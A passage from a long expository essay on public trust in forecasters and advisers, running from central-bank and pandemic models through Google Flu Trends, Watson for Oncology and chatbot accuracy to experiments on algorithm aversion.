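| Who had an alternative | All customers, who could cancel or switch | Buyers of mortgage bonds, who could stop buying | Readers of forecasts, though no other forecaster was reliably better |
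| Who had to go on relying | Nobody | Many banks, insurers and funds | Anyone whose loan or savings follow Bank Rate |

By O'Neill's test, customers who stayed with the market letters showed some trust because they were free to leave, while investors and borrowers bound by rules or loan terms showed little. But staying was poor evidence that the letters deserved trust, since their forecasts had no visible skill.

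Predictors also face less pressure to improve when people are obliged to use them. Market letters closed when they lost their readers, but the rating agencies recovered their revenue within three years of failing on a huge scale. The Bank's position is as secure as theirs, but it had to answer to Parliament and the public, and it invited a critic in and published his findings. The agencies faced lawsuits and new inspections, but issuers still usually pay for the ratings.

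The Bank of England now faces another test of its forecasts. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) puts inflation at 3.5% in September and expects about 5% by the middle of 2027, followed by a fall. It finds little sign so far that higher energy prices are spreading to wages and other prices, but warns that five years of high inflation may have made people quicker to raise both. The committee raised Bank Rate to 4%, and borrowers will be paying more well before anyone can tell whether the forecast was right.

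## Public-health experts and pandemic models since 2020

In March 2020 governments had to decide whether to close schools and workplaces before anyone could check the forecasts of what would happen if they stayed open. The Bank of England also has to act on inflation forecasts before it can check them. But an epidemic forecast can also prevent what it predicts, because people who believe it stay at home.

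### What the Imperial College model projected

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9. It influenced policy in several countries, including Britain, which went into lockdown a week later.

The team simulated each person in Great Britain, assigning them a household and, where it applied, a school or workplace. The virus spread in those places and in the wider community. Based on early outbreaks, mostly in China, the team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of those infected would die. The epidemic would start to shrink once 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of people were immune, because each case would then infect fewer than one other person on average. But people who were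 already ill would go on infecting others, and in the simulation 81% of the population eventually caught the virus. Taking 0.9% of 81% of 65 million people gives about 470,000 deaths, close to the simulation's 510,000. The team projected 2.2 million deaths for the United States.

Those were the figures for doing nothing. Report 9 also gave projections for other policies:

| Policy in Great Britain | Projected deaths |
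|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolate the sick, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart from others | about 260,000 |
| Isolate, quarantine, close schools and keep everyone apart whenever critical-care cases climb | 34,000 to 39,000 |

The last row assumes that the government brings back the strictest measures when critical-care units see 300 or 400 new cases in a week. Bringing them back at a lower number of cases gave fewer deaths.

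The team described the first row as the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", but many people read its figure of 510,000 deaths as a forecast. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the lockdown in place, British deaths might stay below 20,000. Some commentators said he had cut his forecast by 96%, but the lower figure was for a different scenario, one with a lockdown. Four days later President Trump made an expected American toll of 100,000 to 200,000 look like a success by comparing it with the 2.2 million deaths projected without controls, and said that such a result would mean "a very good job".

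Nobody can check the projection of 510,000 deaths, because Britain never let the epidemic spread uncontrolled. Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) describes a later estimate, also from Imperial, that lockdowns and other measures had prevented 470,000 deaths in the UK by 4 May 2020, and 3.1 million in eleven European countries. Like the projection, that estimate left out the caution people would have shown without any orders, so it isn't an independent check. Sweden gives some idea of the effect of voluntary caution. It closed much less than its neighbours, and its death rate in 2020 was about ten times Norway's but lower than Britain's.

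The team's lower figures proved less accurate than the famous one. British hospital deaths passed 20,000 on 25 April, exactly a month after Ferguson spoke, and more than 150,000 people died of COVID-19 in Britain within two years. This is an imperfect test of the forecasts, because the government did not turn measures on and off as in the simulation and more infectious variants appeared. Still, the lower figures were too optimistic, while Ferguson's critics mostly accused him of alarmism.

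Critics also attacked the quality of the team's computer code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files that produce the report's tables, and an outside checker certified that the results could be reproduced. Reproducing the results doesn't show that the assumptions behind them were right.

### When a warning works

People who act on a warning and then see no disaster can't easily tell whether the warning was right. Suppose someone thinks a threat is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, disaster follows 95% of the time when nobody acts and 10% of the time when everybody does. If it is imaginary, nothing happens either way. If everybody acts and nothing happens, that person's estimate of the chance that the threat was real should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

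Under Bayes' rule, a person who remembers the precautions multiplies the odds that the threat was real by 0.9 after the quiet outcome, so their belief falls only from 50% to 47%. A person who forgets the precautions multiplies the odds by 0.05 after the same outcome, and their belief falls to about 5%. Only the second person thinks the experts raised a false alarm.

The Year 2000 computer problem arose because many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

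The best evidence against this view comes from places where nobody fixed the fault. In January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and nobody noticed until May. As a result, staff wrongly told more than 150 women that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. However, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few failures. They may have benefited from software that others had already corrected, and they often depended less on computers. The fault was real, but Quiggin's comparison suggests that much of the repair work could have waited until something broke.

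That kind of comparison is one way to judge a warning that people heeded. Forecasters can also publish in advance what they expect with and without the precautions, as the Imperial team did. The public can then compare the outcome with the forecast for the precautions that were taken, but only if somebody reminds them that there was more than one forecast.

### The advice on masks

Health officials also changed their advice on masks. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they were "NOT effective" for ordinary people and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, recommended that everyone wear cloth face coverings where it was hard to keep a distance. The World Health Organization made a similar change in June.

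The advice changed partly because of new evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Changing advice for this reason is part of an adviser's job. But the supply of masks had also shaped the first message. That June, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, said officials had been worried about a shortage. Listeners could reasonably wonder how masks could be useless to them and vital to nurses. "Masks may help a little, but hospitals need them more" would have been much easier to reconcile with the later advice.

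The later evidence fits this modest version. In a large trial in Bangladeshi villages, promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11%, but the effect of cloth masks was too small to be sure of. The CDC changed its advice twice more in 2021. In May it told vaccinated Americans they could go without masks in most places, and in July, after the Delta variant spread, it asked many of them to wear masks indoors again.

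### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often avoid talking about uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Their average ratings, on a seven-point scale, were:

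| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and barely affected trust in its source (0.03). A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. In the BBC experiment, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range ("between 3.7% and 4.1%"). They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. In the experiment on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but a range or a verbal warning affected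 their trust no differently from anyone else's.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied how 10,519 people responded to COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range around a statistic may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

These experiments mostly concerned present or past facts, and participants never learned later that a number had been wrong, whereas pandemic projections were repeatedly wrong in public. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) came closer to that situation. It reports five survey experiments in which more than 6,000 Americans read messages about COVID-19 science that varied in who was criticising it and how much uncertainty they conveyed. Stressing the uncertainty of projections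 lowered trust in some of the experiments. Playing it down raised support for science-based policy at first, but a later reversal of the projections reduced that gain and could even lower trust in science.

So an official who sounds certain gains some trust at first but risks losing more later. That risk grows with how often the projection needs revising, which in a new epidemic is very often. The results also suggest that officials can be open about uncertainty with little loss of trust by giving a range, which reduced trust much less than a vague warning did.

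### A general fall and a split between parties

The share of American adults with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, according to *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024). Trust fell in every age, sex, race, income and education group. The online survey collected 582,634 responses over 24 rounds.

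That fall is probably somewhat overstated. Until August 2022 the survey question was whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing in handling the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards it was whether they would do what is right in general. Perlis and colleagues gave both versions to 4,001 people and found a strong correlation of 0.76. But that only shows that the same people gave relatively high answers to both, and the averages could still have differed. Most people had also moved only one step on the answer scale. In 2023, 47% had "some" trust and only 11% had less.

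Trust in scientists became more divided by party. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023, then rose to 76% in 2024, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). Pew found that the share fell by 22 points among Republicans between April 2020 and December 2021. In the survey Pew published in January 2026, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had that much confidence.

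The CDC's reputation split much further by party. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports how many Americans have told Gallup since 2003 that the agency does an excellent or good job. That share fell from 60% in 2013 to 50% in 2014, the year Ebola reached the United States, but recovered to 66% by 2017. It then dropped from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021 and stayed there. Among Republicans, the drop was from 70% to 16%. In 2024, the share was 19% among Republicans and 65% among Democrats.

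Many people evidently thought that the CDC had done a poor or middling job but was still worth listening to. In polls by Harvard's school of public health, about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the agency's health recommendations throughout 2022 to 2025, while its job rating in Gallup's polls stayed near 40%.

### Errors, overstatement, politics or misinformation?

The CDC made serious errors. Its first test kits in February 2020 were faulty, which delayed testing for weeks while the virus spread. But Democrats and Republicans lived through the same errors, and in September 2023, 88% of Democrats trusted the CDC for information about vaccines, compared with 40% of Republicans, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. The errors could still have contributed to this gap if people who already distrusted the government took them more seriously, as studies of nuclear power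 and genetically modified food suggest they would.

Officials also overstated what they knew. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that the data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and the agency softened the claim within days. That summer the Delta variant infected many vaccinated people, though the vaccines still gave strong protection against severe illness and death. The survey experiments by Kreps and Kriner show how such a reversal can lower trust. The effect of the CDC's reversal on trust outside a survey is unknown, because many other events could have affected trust at the same time.

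Misinformation can change people's intentions, at least briefly. After Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, the share who would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about 6 points in each country. But that share was at most a little over half before they saw the claims, and party differences in trust were far larger than 6 points. KFF reports that frequent users of social media for health information are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. These users may have learned the claims online or gone looking for people who agreed with them.

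The general fall in trust has other possible causes. When Perlis and colleagues analysed explanations from 200 people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals, the most common complaints were putting money before patients (35%) and poor or negligent care (27.5%). Only 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas. These are old grievances, and the people who held them were a small minority, so they don't explain why so many others moved from "a lot" of trust to "some". In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community also fell sharply in 2022. According to *the surprising truth about trust in science*, research links this drop to a wider loss of trust in civic institutions.

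Politics is the best-supported cause of the split. Most of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when the agencies' leaders changed and the two parties switched positions.

### New leaders at the CDC

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose new ones. In January 2026 the CDC, which had recommended routine vaccination for all children against 17 diseases, cut that number to 11. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that in August President Trump signed an order calling for doctors to spread childhood shots over separate visits.

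Three series of polls follow what happened to trust in the CDC:

| Question | Dates | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the CDC do an excellent or good job? (Gallup) | 2024 to September 2026 | 19% to 32% | 65% to 20% |
| Do you trust its health recommendations? (Harvard) | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 63% to 67% | 92% to 34% |
| Do you trust it for vaccine information? (KFF) | September 2023 to January 2026 | 40% to 43% | 88% to 55% |

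In every series Democrats lost far more trust than Republicans gained, so trust fell overall. Gallup's figure for all adults dropped to 26%, the lowest on record. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults, found that total trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 77% to 50% in a year, and the share who trusted them "a great deal" fell from 38% to 12%.

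Polls differ on which party is now more trusting. Harvard found Republicans twice as trusting as Democrats, while KFF's January poll still had Democrats ahead. This is partly because the polls asked different questions. A Republican may like the new dietary advice, which Harvard's question covers, but still doubt anything the agency publishes about vaccines. Gallup's party figures are also imprecise, because only about 600 people answered its question about the CDC.

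Kennedy predicted that the shorter vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF (2026) asked people who had heard about the change, and 53% said it made them trust the federal health agencies less, while 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Among Democrats, 80% said they trusted the agencies less, while about half of Republicans said the change made no difference. Even among supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement, 28% said they trusted the agencies more and 27% said they trusted them less.

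A rational public could lose trust this quickly. Different people were now giving the CDC's advice, so the agency's past record had become weaker evidence about its next recommendation. Democrats therefore had reason to revise their trust, and Republicans who had objected to the previous leaders could give the same reason for their own smaller revision. The figures can't show how many people in either party looked at the evidence on vaccines and how many looked only at who was in charge.

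Other advisers kept more of the public's trust. Harvard found that 66% of adults trusted their state health agency's recommendations, down from 80%, and 70% trusted their local agency's, down from 82%. According to KFF, doctors remain the most trusted source of health information among members of both parties, despite the fall in trust that Perlis and colleagues recorded.

Meanwhile the CDC has been giving less advice. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the agency's decisions on vaccines had almost stopped by September 2026. In November, a person quoted in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) suggested checking what the CDC publishes against other sources. Doctors can do that for measles because the evidence goes back decades. In the first weeks of a new epidemic,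 there would be few other sources to check, and most American doctors would be waiting to hear from the CDC.

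## Computer advisers in public use, from Google Flu Trends to chatbots

American doctors tell the CDC each week how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms, and the agency publishes the totals one to two weeks later. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a website that estimated the same figure within about a day from people's searches. Many technology writers took it as proof that enough data could replace slow official statistics. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015, after years of errors.

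### Google Flu Trends

Google's engineers described their method in the journal Nature. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and tested how closely the weekly count of each one had followed the CDC's figures since 2003. Then they added the best-matching searches together, one at a time. The combined count fitted best with 45 searches. The fit got much worse at the 81st, "oscar nominations", which people look up every winter whether or not they are ill. The final model was

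log-odds that a doctor's visit is for flu-like illness = a + b × log-odds that a search is one of the 45

Log-odds means the logarithm of the odds. The engineers chose a and b to fit past figures. In a flu season they had set aside for testing, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

With so many searches to choose from, some will match the flu by luck. If only one unrelated search in 100,000 matched, 50 million searches would contain 500 false matches. Cowles had faced the same problem with stock-market forecasters.

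Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, which then overestimated flu. In February 2013 Nature reported that its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than twice the CDC's.

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (Science, 2014), David Lazer and three colleagues analysed the errors in Google Flu Trends. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, while a simple formula that used only the CDC's older figures was off by 0.31. Combining the two cut the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. Lazer and his colleagues blamed search terms that matched flu only because both rose in winter, and Google's changes to its search engine, which had begun suggesting further searches and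 possible diagnoses. News stories about flu probably also made healthy people search for symptoms.

Anyone could check Google's estimates against the CDC's figures within two weeks, and the CDC had never stopped tracking flu, so few people were worse off when Google Flu Trends closed. Nobody seems to have polled the public about the site. Trust fell mainly among scientists and journalists.

### Watson for Oncology

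IBM's Watson for Oncology advised doctors how to treat cancer, whereas Google Flu Trends had only made predictions. IBM had built the original Watson to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and in February 2011 Watson beat two of the show's greatest champions. IBM said medicine would come next. In 2012 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed to train a version for oncologists. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Hospitals in India, Thailand, South Korea and China bought it.

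The health-news site STAT reported in 2017 and 2018 that the advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology mostly reflected the preferences of Sloan Kettering's doctors, who had trained it on a small number of cases, many of them invented. Customers could easily imagine that the program had drawn its own conclusions from the medical literature. STAT also obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test, the program suggested treating a severely bleeding lung-cancer patient with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The patient was invented, so the advice harmed nobody.

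Several hospitals measured how often the program agreed with their own doctors. In Bangalore it agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancers, but a Korean hospital found agreement on only about half of its colon cancers. In a Chinese study, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer, partly because doctors there treat stomach cancer differently. When the program agreed with the doctors, its advice didn't change the treatment. The studies didn't follow patients, so they couldn't show whose advice was better when the two disagreed.

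IBM stopped selling Watson for Oncology in 2020 and sold much of its health business in 2022. The quiz Watson won had tested how quickly a computer could find a known answer in a large body of text. Choosing a cancer treatment often means deciding between options when nobody knows the answer, so the win was weak evidence that Watson could help with it. Croesus made a similar mistake when he tested the oracle at Delphi on what was in his cauldron and then asked it about a war.

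### Chatbots: use and stated trust

Chatbots answer questions on almost anything. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google, Anthropic and others followed. In six countries that Oxford's Reuters Institute surveys every year, weekly use of such tools grew from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026). It reached 51% in 2026, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). About a fifth of respondents now ask AI for advice each week.

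NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about a quarter of American adults had used AI for health information, and that fewer fully trusted it. Its follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found the largest increases in use among people over 45 and first-time users. In 2024, KFF found that 17% of adults asked chatbots about health at least once a month, and KFF (2026) puts the figure at 29%. In the 2024 poll, 56% of people who used AI were not confident that its health information was accurate.

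ABC News' *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,075 people, which found that about one in five Americans who had looked for financial advice in the past year had asked AI. Only 3% of all adults trusted it "a great deal", and about three in ten had at least some confidence in it. About eight in ten had at least some confidence in human financial advisers, yet only a third of those who wanted advice went to one. Gallup ran the survey with Edward Jones, which sells the services of human advisers.

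On politics, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, found that 11% got information about the government from a chatbot every day. Only 7% trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for this information, the lowest figure among fifteen sources, though the gap between chatbots and the next few sources is within the margin of error. Low trust is also common among other frequently used sources. For example, 42% used social media for this information every day, and 12% trusted it that much.

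In the Reuters Institute's survey of dozens of countries, 10% of people used chatbots for news every week, and 20% trusted news from chatbots.

Stated trust is low but rising. In 2024, 5% of Americans were very or extremely confident that information from AI was reliable, and 64% had little or no confidence. AP-NORC found that these shares were 9% and 49% by 2026.

### Trust in the companies

People can trust an answer without trusting the company that produced it. In Lee and See's terms, the answers show a system's performance, and the company's motives concern its purpose. Two reports suggest that people trust the companies less than the answers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which distrust extended to the executives promoting AI, and its headline calls the makers "even less trusted". *New YouGov polls find Brits really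 don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the large AI firms. The British figure is only a rough guide to whether people trust the companies' good faith, because people can dislike a company without expecting it to mislead them.

Good faith matters little when someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, but it matters more when the company behind it could profit from the answer, as it might with investments or politics. Certified financial planners have a legal duty to give the most suitable advice, and AI tools do not. One planner told the Associated Press, "There's no AI that is a fiduciary", meaning an adviser legally bound to put the client first.

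### Why use grows while stated trust stays low

People most often cite convenience as their reason for using AI. In Simon's survey, 64% of respondents said they used it because it was faster and easier, and only 21% because it was more reliable than other sources. This is sensible for many questions. If a wrong answer wastes a few minutes, an adviser that is right four times in five but replies at once may be better than one that is always right but takes a day.

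Lack of alternatives explains a smaller part of people's use of AI for advice. About one in five people who ask AI about health give cost or access to care as a major reason, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), and the share is higher among the young and the poor. Gallup found a similar pattern in financial advice. About a quarter of young adults who wanted advice asked AI, and few of them paid a professional. Among baby boomers, 7% asked AI and 55% went to a professional. But most people who use AI could have searched the web, and 73% of those seeking financial advice did their own research online.

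The biggest reason is that the people who distrust AI are mostly not the people who use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives both figures for the same 1,090 Americans:

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults, April 2025 | Share of adults, November 2025 | At least some trust in AI information, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 12% | 16% | 73% |
| Occasional | 23% | 26% | 56% |
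| Never | 51% | 38% | 20% |

Weighting the last column by the November shares gives an average of about 51%, and weighting it by the April shares gives 43%. So if each group's trust had stayed the same, the spread of AI alone would have raised average trust by about eight points in seven months. An average near 50% includes both regular users, who mostly trust AI, and people who have never used it, who mostly don't.

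NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. That is plausible, but a single survey can't rule out the reverse, that people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they started using AI. If trust comes first, new users will still have their doubts, and average trust will rise more slowly than this calculation suggests.

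Simon reports that 76% of people who used AI for advice trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used it for news. The Reuters Institute's wider survey found lower trust in AI news, 44% among chatbot users and 17% among other people. Trust among users depends on the country, the question and how the researchers define a user. The KFF finding from 2024 is the best evidence that many people rely on AI without trusting it, at least for health. Some of them check the answers, and a later KFF poll found that 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health went on to see a doctor or other provider.

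Use also grows because AI now appears where people haven't asked for it. In Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-written answer in a search engine in the past week. O'Neill's test infers trust from what people choose, so it is little use for judging whether someone who reads the first thing on the page trusts it.

### How often chatbots are wrong about voting

Researchers tested chatbots heavily before the American elections of November 2026, partly because voting rules have definite answers. The tests gave very different error rates:

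| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | Election questions to four chatbots | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
| Study reported by Time, September | Voting questions | Nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated |
| Washington Post, October | Voter guides for an address in every county, from six chatbots | 48% did not name the congressional district |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Questions on how to vote, to seven chatbots | 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter |

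*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports the first result, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) the second, and *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) the third. The results differ partly because the testers counted differently. An incomplete answer is a failure in one test and acceptable in another, just as FitzRoy's storm warnings scored 61% or 89% depending on the method.

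The last test is the most useful because its researchers counted serious errors separately. McQue (2026) reported it for the public broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's findings, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the misleading answers could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The researchers said they got comparable results on the ordinary website.

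If errors are independent, a voter who asks five questions, each with a 5.9% chance of a misleading answer, has a 26% chance of getting at least one misleading answer. In practice, errors cluster in particular chatbots and states, so some voters get several and most get none. Voters can easily check answers on their state's official election website, but in a study of nearly 1,000 answers, States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots directed people to these sites less than half the time.

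Chatbots also have to be compared with what people would otherwise use. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Someone interviewed for the story said a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to a web search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

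### An error during an emergency

A voter usually has days to check a deadline, but people on a beach after a tsunami warning may have an hour or two. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. The San Francisco news site SFGATE and other outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told users Hawaii's warning was over while it was still in force. Google's AI search summaries reportedly gave wrong information too.

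The waves did little damage in Hawaii, and nobody appears to have died there because of a wrong answer. The evidence is mostly screenshots, so it's unclear how many people saw or acted on these answers. But this was the most dangerous kind of error, because it told people they were safe. A chatbot that is right about most tsunami questions can still make it by relying on an hour-old page.

### AI and the best human forecasters

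Researchers ask chatbots for probabilities, though few other people do. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, collects questions about future events, such as whether an economic figure will rise or a conflict will spread, and scores the chatbots' answers once the results are known. It mainly compares them with those of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

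In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% would score 0.25. AI models had already outperformed the members of the public who took part. The institute calculated that if the models kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

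Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, said in June 2026 that AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). These comparisons use average scores over many questions, most of which resolve within months, so they give little information about rare disasters.

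The voting tests alone would lead someone to think AI unreliable, while ForecastBench alone might lead them to trust it more than nearly any human. Either judgment could be right for the kind of question tested. Similarly, the best AI weather models beat traditional ones on most measures, but that doesn't make a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline any better.

### What success in mathematics shows about other questions

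AI's greatest public success came in mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

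Someone who hears about the proofs should raise their estimate of AI's reliability somewhat on any question that depends on reasoning, though the proofs don't show that AI must be right about pensions or medicines. The same general models work on mathematics and on everyday questions, and careful reasoning helps with both. IBM, by contrast, had built Watson's quiz player for one game.

Other errors have nothing to do with reasoning. A chatbot that gives last year's registration deadline has used an old page, and being better at proofs would not correct that. Mathematicians can also check a proof without waiting for events, while advice about a pension may take thirty years to check. According to the Xena Project, almost half of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code that a proof-checking program can verify, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model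 that wrote the manuscripts was not on sale, so a person using a free chatbot was consulting a different and weaker system.

Surveys can't yet show whether the public has made this leap. Gallup, KFF and AP-NORC all finished the polls described here before October.

### Has any public error reduced use?

No public AI error so far appears to have caused a lasting fall in overall chatbot use. In February 2023 Google's first chatbot, Bard, made a mistake about a space telescope in its own advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google renamed Bard Gemini a year later, and it is now among the most widely used chatbots. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries suggested putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. Google restricted the summaries for some searches, then extended them to many more countries. Weekly use of AI in the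 six countries surveyed by the Reuters Institute nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026, although newspapers reported errors throughout.

Google Flu Trends and Watson for Oncology lost their users, and two differences from chatbots may explain why. Both had an outside standard that exposed their mistakes, the CDC's figures for Flu Trends and doctors' own judgment for Watson. Their users could also easily go back to what they had done before. A chatbot's mistakes are scattered over millions of private conversations, and many users never find out about them. People who do notice a mistake can tell themselves that the next version will be better. Like the excuses of the Azande, this belief protects the predictor's reputation, but with AI it has often been true.

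The surveys don't rule out smaller losses. They count people who use any AI tool, so someone who gave up on one chatbot after a bad answer and switched to another would still count as a user. Among Americans aged 30 to 44, NORC found that the share using AI in their personal lives fell from 70% to 65% between August and November 2025, while it rose in every other age group. The November survey included only 1,090 people, so a drop of that size could be chance.

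## Experiments on how people learn to trust computer advice

Surveys show that regular users of AI trust it more than other people do, but surveys can't show whether use builds trust or trust leads to use. Experiments can, because researchers control what each participant sees. Before ChatGPT appeared, psychologists ran such experiments with advice from statistical formulas, and their best-known results seemed to contradict each other.

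### Dropping a formula that beat them

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas usually predict better than experts. Yet people often prefer a human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether this is partly because they have seen the formula make mistakes.

In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used details such as test scores and interview quality to predict each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, a second made 15 predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for the next ten students, earning $1 for each prediction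 within five percentiles of the true result.

People who had seen the model's record chose it less often than people who had not. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both records saw the model beat the human, yet this group was among the least likely to choose the model. Their preference cost them money. In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Seeing human errors did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose the human.

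Some of the loss of confidence was reasonable. In the practice round, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Someone who guessed 50 for every student would be off by about 25, so anyone who had expected the model to be very accurate had good reason to be disappointed. But they were mistaken to switch to human forecasts, which were less accurate than the model's.

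In another task, participants predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Seeing the model's record again made people less likely to choose it, even though it was wrong by about four places and people were wrong by about eight. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain it.

### Preferring a formula before seeing its mistakes

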